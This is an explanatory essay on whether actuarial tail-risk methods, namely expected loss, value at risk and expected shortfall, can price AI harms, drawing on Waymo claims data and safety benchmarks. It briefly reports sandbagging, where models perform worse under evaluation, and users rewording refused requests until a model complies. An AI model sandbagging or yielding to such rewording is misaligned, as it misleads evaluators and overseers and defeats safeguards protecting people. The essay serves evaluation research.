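# What insurance and actuarial tail-risk methods can and cannot offer AI evaluation

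## How do insurers estimate losses, and what do AI evaluations measure?

Actuaries are insurance statisticians who estimate how much a group of people or firms will lose to fires, crashes, storms or lawsuits over a coming period. They pay particular attention to the tail of the distribution, where the rare, very large losses lie. AI evaluation is a much younger practice in which developers, governments and outside researchers test an AI system, usually before its release, to find out what it can do and how often it does something harmful. Both groups deal with failures that mostly have not happened yet, but normally only actuaries estimate the amount of harm. AI researchers, and lately insurers whose customers want cover for AI, are therefore interested in whether actuarial methods could estimate the harm from AI systems.

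### Expected loss and the premium

A shop knows what its stock cost before selling it. An insurer learns the cost of a policy only afterwards, so it has to estimate, and Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, set out the standard way of doing so. It starts from exposure, the amount of activity or value that could suffer a loss. In home insurance one house covered for one year makes one exposure; for injuries at work, US insurers count hundreds of dollars of payroll. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposures. Severity is the total loss divided by the number of claims, in other words the size of the average claim. In the textbook's example 2,000,000 exposures produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million, which gives a frequency of 5% and a severity of $3,000. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

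expected loss per exposure = frequency × severity = 0.05 × $3,000 = $150

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $150 million has the same expected loss, but insurers would not treat the two risks the same way because pooling affects them differently.

If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing 100 in a year, and their losses are independent, the average loss per customer is 1. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically are from the average, is about 10 per customer, or ten times the average. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent risks add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of customers, while the expected total grows in proportion to the number. The pool therefore has an expected loss of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about √10,000 × 10, or 1,000. In about two years out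 of three, total losses are between 9,000 and 11,000.

*Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown, 2005), a study note for actuarial examinations, applies the same theorem to 100 car owners. Each has a 20% chance of an accident, with repairs costing from 500 to 15,000. One owner's expected loss is 750, and the standard deviation is 2,442, more than three times as much. For all 100 owners together, the standard deviation is about a third of the expected total loss.

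The premium is the expected loss plus a loading. Anderson and Brown add 30% to the 750 and charge 975, with the extra 225 going towards expenses and claims beyond the expected amount. On 100 cars that raises 22,500, which is less than one standard deviation of the claims (24,418), so a moderately bad year would use it up. On 10,000 cars the same 30% would raise 2.25 million against a standard deviation of about 244,000. A big pool can therefore charge each customer much less for uncertainty, provided the estimates are right and the losses are independent. Werner and Modlin note that an insurer also needs to earn a return on its capital, the money it keeps in case premiums fall short, so the price must allow for that too.

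The capital an insurer needs depends on how large its losses could be in a bad year, which insurers commonly express as a return period. A "1-in-200-year" loss is the amount that a year's losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Statisticians call this amount the value at risk at 99.5%, and they call the average of the losses beyond it the expected shortfall. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is about 5% over a decade and about 63% over two centuries, so more than a third of 200-year periods would pass without one, even though the phrase is easy to misread as a schedule. In the pool of 10,000 customers, the 1-in-200-year total is around 12,600, only a quarter above the average, because a pool of many small independent risks has hardly any tail.

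Return periods can also be measured in units of exposure instead of calendar time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI insurance by a large group of insurers and AI researchers, reports that nuclear insurers once estimated roughly one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident about every four years, and the government's implies one about every 200 years. A retrospective study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

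### What AI evaluations report

Insurers have not settled how an underwriter, the person who decides what to insure and on what terms, should estimate losses from AI. The Royal Gazette quotes Freddie Scarratt, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, wondering whether to use lawsuits to estimate the frequency and severity of losses or to "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". AI evaluations are the closest thing to that stress test.

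The most common kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Capability benchmarks measure a success rate, such as the share of science questions a model gets right. Safety benchmarks usually measure a failure rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes how the large developers assemble prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, score the responses, and compare the result with earlier models or with a threshold. They then publish it in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. AdvBench, a well-known public set, has 520 prompts.

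In red teaming, testers play the attacker and may keep changing their approach until the system does something it should not. They produce a list of weaknesses and often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. Kaur argues that this rate always depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and how they sampled, as well as on the model. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Trout and colleagues value red teaming mainly for estimating severity, since it shows how bad a failure can get, such as the most sensitive data a deployment will leak under pressure. They prefer to estimate frequency with performance evaluations, which imitate the conditions of one deployment and count the failures. They consider benchmarks "blunt instruments", good for comparing models and spotting trends but poor for pricing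 a specific use.

Developers also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A threshold might be, for example, the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Developers evaluate whether a model has reached the threshold. The result can trigger a decision, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to misuse the model or how much damage misuse would cause.

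### From a failure rate to an amount of harm

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and wrote down what is missing as a product:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

This is the actuary's formula with frequency split into prevalence and failure rate. Prevalence is how often the dangerous situation comes up in real use, and the failure rate is how often the system then goes wrong. Existing benchmarks measure only the failure rate.

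Prevalence alone can change how risks rank. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with data from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The model failed to refuse similar shares of test prompts about violence and extremism (15%) and sexual content (19%). But sexual content made up 5.9% of the real queries and violence 0.8%. If the test rates held in use, a million queries would produce about 1,200 failures involving violence and 11,500 involving sexual content. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of chatbot use, so the tenfold gap is better evidence that prevalence matters than of how large the gap really is.

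The number of users matters too. In a test of responses to American teenagers in distress, the same researchers found that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 fell below an acceptable standard equally often in scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, 12.5% of the time. From rough figures for each platform's reach they estimated 46,200 such conversations a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. After weighting by the seriousness of the scenario and by how far the answers fell short, they put the potential harm at about 14 times as much for the OpenAI model. Usage differed 20-fold, so per conversation the Anthropic model actually came out somewhat worse. A pass rate of 87.5% for both shows neither difference. (These are estimates of exposure to poor answers; nobody observed the outcomes.)

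The benchmarks are weakest at measuring severity. Of the 210 in the review, 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Tests of AI agents (systems that act through software tools instead of only answering) are no better. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 of these tests and finds two that explicitly weight results by severity and none whose results anyone has checked against records of real incidents. Those records would not be enough to check severity scores anyway, because public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give the cost in dollars, according to Trout and colleagues.

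A severity estimate has to include more than a typical value. Yu and colleagues use 202 US awards of statutory damages for copyright infringement to show what one kind of AI failure might cost. On a logarithmic scale, the awards centre on $31,591, and the range within two standard deviations runs from $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards followed a lognormal curve (a bell curve on that logarithmic scale) with this centre and spread, the average award would be around $400,000, about thirteen times the typical one, because a few huge awards pull it up. Since expected loss depends on the average, the tail matters for estimating expected loss as well as worst cases.

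All of this assumes that the failure rate in testing carries over to real use, which may often not be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It also notes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging.

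In June 2026 Ed Pocock, global head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, published a report on what insurers should make of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Much of the report concerns evaluation in general. He told Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, that insurers want to know "how models fail, how often they fail, and whether those failures could be correlated", and that benchmarks indicate only what a model can do under controlled conditions. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), a summary in Risk & Insurance, adds that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which inflates the scores, and that the top models now all score near the maximum on several popular tests. It gives about 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of advanced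 science and about 98% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a programming test, scores that insurers cannot use to tell a good risk from a bad one.

This criticism of capability benchmarks is fair but a little easy, since their designers never meant them to be used for pricing. Safety benchmarks do measure how often models fail, though only on the prompts in the test. The point about correlation is the hardest to answer. A 1% failure rate could mean scattered mistakes that affect a different customer each time, or every customer's copy failing on the same 1% of inputs on the same day. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second an insurer could face many claims at once. Pocock expects that insurers without independent access to the models will end up "loading for uncertainty", which means charging for what they do not know on top of the risk itself.

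### Four assumptions

Better measurement of prevalence and severity would still leave the assumptions that make insurance arithmetic work, and AI strains all four of them.

One condition for estimating losses this way is that enough losses have already happened. Chance typically changes the count by about 0.3% when there are 100,000 claims, as in the textbook example, but by half when there are only four. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, find that historical data on losses from generative AI are scarce. Test failures can be used in place of claims when the failure is fairly common. Kaur calculates that finding no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14. The same result multiplies the odds of 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

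Pooling also relies on losses being independent. Anderson and Brown warn against insuring all the shops in one area against fire, because one blaze could spread to the rest. Suppose a single cause struck either everybody or nobody in the pool of 10,000 customers. The expected total would still be 10,000, but one year in a hundred would cost 1,000,000. AI deployments could also share a cause of loss. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of them.

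Insurers also assume that losses are accidental, and Anderson and Brown say losses should be outside the policyholder's control. But users deliberately cause many AI failures by rewording a refused request until the model complies. A failure rate measured on randomly chosen queries is a poor guide to how often a model will fail when a user is trying to make it fail.

The process that produces losses must also stay the same, or change in ways an actuary can correct for. Werner and Modlin adjust old claims for inflation, new laws and changes in the mix of customers before using them to set next year's price. For AI, Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, two-year-old claims come from systems that could complete tasks about one sixty-fourth as long as today's systems can.

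## What have claims data shown about driverless cars?

Driverless taxis suit actuarial methods better than any other AI system now in wide use. Their exposure is easy to measure in miles. The harms are vehicle damage and injuries, which people usually report and insurers know how to price. Human drivers make comparable mistakes on the same streets, so hundreds of thousands of claims provide a baseline, but there is no similar baseline for chatbots. The most complete evidence comes from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, which carries passengers in several US cities without a human driver.

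### How many miles are enough?

Ten years ago, driverless cars had driven too few miles to show much about how safe they were. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

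Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance p of a failure, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without any failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero. A perfect score on a safety test of 520 randomly chosen prompts gives a bound of about 0.6%, so it can't rule out a failure rate of one in 200.

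US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But putting 10,000 cars on the road is already a deployment, so the public would be taking part in the test.

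Those 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries needs only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars to the public.

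That was right for deaths, and additional driving did not soon change it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles and acknowledged that this was too few to draw useful conclusions about the most severe crashes. The outlook for injuries turned out better than the 2016 figures suggest. The distance required falls steeply as the gap between driverless cars and human drivers widens, and the gap was much wider than 20%. Waymo also reported in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, about three times what Google's fleet had driven in six years.

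### Liability claims

A joint team at Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), made the first comparison based on insurance claims. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode et al., 2023) counted liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from whoever is responsible for an injury or damage. Claims cover many crashes that are never reported to the police. An insurance adjuster also decides how much of the blame each side bears, so paid claims are a reasonable stand-in for crashes the policyholder helped to cause.

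The human baseline drew on more than 600,000 claims from 125 billion miles of driving. The researchers based it on cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated, and weighted San Francisco and Phoenix by how much Waymo drove in each. They also had records of Waymo's cars under human supervision and under full human control.

| Who was driving the Waymo cars | Miles | Injury claims per million miles (human baseline) | Property claims per million miles (human baseline) |
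|---|---|---|---|
| Software, nobody at the wheel | 3.9 million | 0 (1.11) | 0.78 (3.26) |
| Software, with a trained person monitoring | 35.2 million | 0.09 (1.09) | 0.17 (3.17) |
| A trained person | 14.4 million | 0.55 (1.01) | 2.22 (3.34) |

The driverless cars had no injury claims in 3.9 million miles, compared with about 4.3 expected at the baseline rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 0.8 claims per million miles. Di Lillo and colleagues give 0.95 because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance above the upper limit and so replaces the 3 with about 3.7. Both limits are below the baseline of 1.11, so the difference is statistically significant, but only just. A single claim would have raised their upper limit to about 1.44 and made the result inconclusive. Injury claims can arrive months after a crash, though the researchers thought late ones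 less likely for Waymo, whose cars record what happens to them.

The bottom row of the table shows that trained people driving Waymo's cars without help from the software had 34% fewer property claims than the local baseline. Some of the driverless cars' advantage may therefore come from the vehicles, or from where and when they were driving. The driverless cars had 65% fewer property claims than those trained drivers, compared with 76% fewer than the baseline, and the two confidence intervals overlap. In 2023, the claims data showed that Waymo's service was safer than the average local driver, but did not settle whether it was safer than a careful professional in the same car.

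Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues repeated the comparison in December 2024 with 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* added a second baseline of newer cars with modern driver-assistance features, to answer the objection that the comparison had been between new cars and old ones. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an actuarial paper, property claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general and 86% lower than for the newer cars. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap.

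Another objection is that the human claim rate depends on an estimate of annual mileage, because insurers usually know how many years they have covered a car but not how far it went. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warns that this estimate may be inaccurate. Waymo's advantage would be larger if people drove less than estimated, and smaller if they drove more. But to erase an 88% difference, the human claim rate would have to be about eight times too high, and nobody has suggested an error of that size. The 2023 baseline also included freeways, where Waymo hardly drove at the time. Crashes per mile differ between freeways and city streets, and the researchers thought that including freeways probably made Waymo look worse by comparison.

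### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo now publishes a running comparison based on crash reports instead of claims. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. That is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes against 58. A count of three could plausibly occur by chance if the underlying average were nine, but not if it were 58.

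These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, and the improvement varies widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where software can stop a car from running a red light, fell by 96%. Software has less control over the driver behind, and front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. They now make up about half of the total.

Choosing a human benchmark is harder than counting Waymo's crashes, because Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while people often drive away from a scrape without telling anyone. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. To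 allow for the difference in reporting, Waymo concentrates on injuries and raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Waymo also adjusts the benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reported reductions of 90% and 71% therefore differ almost entirely because of the benchmark.

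An outside study confirms the direction of the result but ranks San Francisco differently. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the Machines*. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco has the worst result of the three cities in this study but the best in Waymo's analysis. Both could be right, because they used different benchmarks and counted different crashes, but an insurer setting a price for San Francisco would still have to choose between them.

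Company authorship is a fair concern, since Waymo employees wrote half of the 2023 claims study and Waymo publishes the running comparison. The concern is smaller because Waymo identifies the crash reports it uses, and anyone can look them up in the federal database. The limited range of driving conditions is a more serious problem. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results apply to those roads and provide little evidence about how the cars would perform on a snowy rural highway.

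The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with no deaths would need to show it was as safe as human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about the human average, and one death would raise it to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national average is also a poor baseline because it includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but there are too few deaths to confirm it directly.

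### One fault in every car

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more times on November 9. Around the same time, another car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

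Two recalls followed on November 20. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other places where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers explains that cars had failed to stay stopped for police signals there. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and one recall still had no fix ten days later.

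None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't appear in counts of claims or crashes. Waymo's published benchmark also leaves out freeways. Even if all 11 had injured someone, adding them to the roughly 180 injury crashes through June would have changed the reduction only from 82% to 81%. Yet a car that enters a work site at freeway speed could kill several people at once, and in a crash rate that counts the same as a crash that bruises one passenger. Claim frequencies have the same limitation, and Di Lillo and colleagues say they did not distinguish between levels of injury. California's regulator acted on near misses, which never reach an insurer as claims.

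When a human driver misreads a row of traffic cones, we learn little about what the next driver will do. Waymo's cars share their software, so any of them can mishandle the same closure, and three went wrong on the same day. A crash rate averaged over millions of miles doesn't show this shared cause of loss.

A repair can also reach every car at once, but each update changes the system, so data from earlier miles describe an older version. Repairs don't always last. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that Waymo was recalling its cars because several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Less than five months later, its cars were entering closed lanes again. Through June, an underwriter would have learned of the problem from the recall notices but not from the crash rate.

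## Which single number should summarise an AI system's harms?

A crash rate gives every crash the same weight. Expected loss accounts for severity, but it can be the same for a steady small loss and a rare large one. Insurers and banks tell these apart with risk measures, which are rules for turning a distribution of losses into one number that reflects the worst cases.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

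The 1-in-200-year loss is one such number, the value at risk (VaR) at 99.5%. For a loss L and a probability β,

VaR_β(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β

At 95%, VaR marks the point where the worst 5% of cases begin. It stays the same however large the losses beyond that point are. Expected shortfall (ES), which many papers call conditional value at risk, is the average loss within the worst 5%:

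ES_β(L) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from β to 1

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that value at risk (VaR) is a strange measure because it gives the least a firm can lose in its worst 5% of cases. Most people would rather know the average loss in those cases.

Suppose two companies each deploy an AI agent, and each deployment has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100 over a year.

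| | One deployment | Two, independent | Two that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| ES at 95% | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

One deployment has a 96% chance of causing no loss, so its VaR at 95% is zero. Its worst 5% of cases are made up of 4% in which it loses 100 and 1% in which it loses nothing, which average 80. With two independent deployments, the chance that neither fails is 0.96², or about 92.2%. That is below 95%, so VaR jumps to 100. Both fail 0.16% of the time, and the worst 5% therefore contains 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100:

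ES = (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2

If the deployments share a fault and always fail together, a loss of 200 becomes 25 times as likely. Yet VaR falls back to zero because the chance of any loss is again only 4%, while ES rises to 160.

### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure ρ should have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has them all. For losses, they are:

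- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A system that never does more harm than another can't have the higher risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c. A certain extra loss of c adds c to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h > 0. Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). Combining two risks never adds to the total.

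VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. In the example, each deployment has a VaR of 0 and the independent pair has a VaR of 100. ES satisfies all four, and Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof of subadditivity. If we simulate 1,000 years for both deployments and take the 50 years with the largest combined loss, the average combined loss is the sum of the two deployments' averages over those same years. Neither average can be higher than that deployment's average over its own 50 worst years, which is its ES, so the combined ES can't exceed the sum of the separate ones. An evaluator who has tested two systems separately can therefore add their ES figures to get an upper limit for both together, provided the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses, but adding their VaR figures doesn't give such a limit.

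The exact definition matters when losses are discrete. A common shortcut averages all losses at or above the VaR. For one deployment the VaR is zero, so the shortcut averages every case and gives 4. For the independent pair it gives 102, far more than 4 + 4. Acerbi and Tasche warn about this problem, which can arise with pass-or-fail safety data.

### Computing it, and what it has to do with scenarios

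Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate ES without finding the VaR first:

ES_β(L) = the minimum over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / (1 − β) }

Here a is a trial threshold, and the second term is the expected amount by which the loss exceeds it, multiplied by 20 when β is 95%. For the independent pair, a threshold of 0 gives 160, a threshold of 100 gives 103.2, and a threshold of 200 gives 200. The minimum is 103.2, and the threshold that produces it is also the VaR. If the distribution is unknown, the average over test results replaces the expectation. The original proof assumed that losses vary continuously, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the approach to discrete losses such as these.

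The formula is easy to optimise, so developers can also use it in training to reduce the worst outcomes. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to improve a model's worst responses to each prompt instead of its average response. They argue that no single tail level suits every use, since medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing, so they trained one model whose tail level the user can set. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this approach did about as well as training a separate model for each level.

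Artzner and colleagues also connected coherent measures to scenarios. Their representation theorem states that every coherent measure can be written as

ρ(L) = the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[L]

where 𝒫 is some set of probability distributions. In words, a coherent measure is always the worst expected loss across a list of scenarios, and any such list gives a coherent measure.

AI evaluators could summarise a model's harms by its worst expected loss across a list of scenarios. Suppose model A has an expected loss of 1 per thousand conversations in office work and 9 in a clinic, while model B has 4 and 5. On a test with 90% office conversations, A averages 1.8 and B averages 4.1. But if the evaluator doesn't know where customers will use the model, B is the safer choice, because its worst expected loss is 5 and A's is 9. This method leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to list.

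For ES at 95%, the list 𝒫 contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was originally. For one deployment, the worst such distribution raises the chance of failure from 4% to 80%, which gives the ES of 80.

### What regulators use

Regulators have not agreed on a measure. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, sets capital at the 99.5% VaR over one year. The Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% ES over the same period. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced a 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES in its revised rules for market risk. If losses follow a bell curve, the change hardly matters, because both measures lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. With a heavier tail, ES is higher. (If the tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite, ES is infinite too.)

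There is an argument for European insurers' continued use of VaR. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, by Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, shows that a merger can make a capital shortfall more likely when a subadditive rule sets the capital. Suppose two independent firms each have a 5% chance of losing 100. The 95% ES is 100 for each, and if each holds that much capital, neither ever runs short. If they merge, the ES is 105. A merged firm holding that much will lose 200 one year in 400 and be 95 short. The paper proposes an extra condition to limit this risk, and finds that VaR at a suitable level meets it at the lowest cost. This objection to subadditive rules concerns how much capital a regulator should let firms release. An evaluator who only describes possible harm releases no capital, so the objection has much less force for AI testing.

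### Trying it on language models

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of ES with the win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others but ignores by how much. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, they scored 12 models on 5,000 instructions using eight automatic metrics, and compared ES at every tail level to avoid choosing one. Flan-T5, a Google model, came sixth by win rate but close to last by ES.

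That result shows a flaw in the win rate more than a need for ES. Flan-T5 also ranked close to last when the researchers compared the models' whole distributions without extra weight on the tail. In a second test, of toxic language from five models, the extra weight did not change the rankings on the full set of prompts.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made the more useful comparison, between ES and the ordinary average. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and collected one answer per prompt. Three language models acted as judges, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated it for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and the researchers turned the ratings into four scores h from 0 to 1. They then combined the four:

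harm score = −ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)]

An answer with no problems gets 0, and one close to 1 on any of the four gets a very high total. The main result for each model is its 95% expected shortfall (ES), the average total over its worst 45 or so answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ES, at 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest, at 8.40. The researchers argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, but their results give this little support. Ranking the models by ES instead of by the average swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in second and third place and leaves the other nine in place. Those two models' confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so even this swap could be chance. The paper says the order of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek's chat model depends on the measure, but they rank seventh and eighth on both. The relative gap between the highest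 and lowest scores is larger on the average (nearly 14-fold) than on ES (5-fold).

Expected shortfall (ES) made more difference to which problem looks worst. Unreliable information had the highest average score in all 11 models, but bias had the highest ES in nine of them. A developer who looked only at averages would work on accuracy first and might miss a smaller number of severely biased answers.

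Using only the worst answers also makes the estimate less precise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7% either side of the average, but about 20% either side of the ES. Abhishek and colleagues could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models by ES. They recommend using it to exclude models above a stated limit rather than to rank models with similar scores, which seems right.

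### Harm scores are not money

The coherence axioms assume that adding and multiplying losses makes sense. That is true for dollars but not obviously for severity scores, since nobody has shown that two answers rated 4 out of 10 are together as harmful as one rated 8. Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are meaningful only as an ordering. If so, calling ES coherent adds little, and its main remaining advantage is that it depends on how bad the worst answers are.

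Even that advantage depends on the scale. Suppose all of model A's worst answers score 0.8 for a single type of harm, while half of model B's score 0.5 and half score 0.99. A has the higher ES, at 0.80 against about 0.75. But if we first apply the logarithm in the SHARP formula to each score, A's ES is 1.61 and B's is 2.65, so B ranks as more dangerous even though the answers are the same. Such rescaling would not change the VaR ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

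The rankings on real data also depend on how harm is scored. When Abhishek and colleagues recalculated the 95% ES using the highest of the four scores for each answer instead of combining them, Qwen3 moved from fifth place to third, and DeepSeek overtook GPT-OSS-120B. Changing the harm score therefore moved more models than switching between ES and the average. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found a similar problem with toxicity ratings, which appeared to have a heavy tail on a probability scale and a light one on a log-odds scale.

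Ranks can get around the lack of a common unit. Nitsure and colleagues replaced each result with its percentile among all the models' results on that metric, then averaged the percentiles. This makes fluency and toxicity comparable, but it discards the size of the failures. The worst of 60,000 answers gets the same percentile whether it is slightly worse than the next one or a thousand times worse, a difference that matters a great deal to an insurer.

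Another way to combine harms into one number is to choose the weights openly. Abhishek and colleagues describe theirs as value judgements that others may want to change. For harms with a market price or a record of court awards, converting to money is better, because the number then has a meaning outside the test. For other harms, reporting a separate expected shortfall (ES) for each type loses less information than a combined score.

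### The worst 5% of a test and the worst 5% of use

A set of sensitive prompts is already a selection from the tail. Suppose prompts like those in SHARP make up 2% of real queries and the other 98% do no harm. The worst 5% of real queries then includes all the sensitive ones, and harmless queries make up the other 3%. The average score across that 5%, which is the 95% expected shortfall (ES) in real use, is 2/5 of the average score on the test. An evaluator who wants the 95% ES in real use should therefore rank models by their test average and ignore the test's own 95% ES, which covers only the worst 0.1% of real use.

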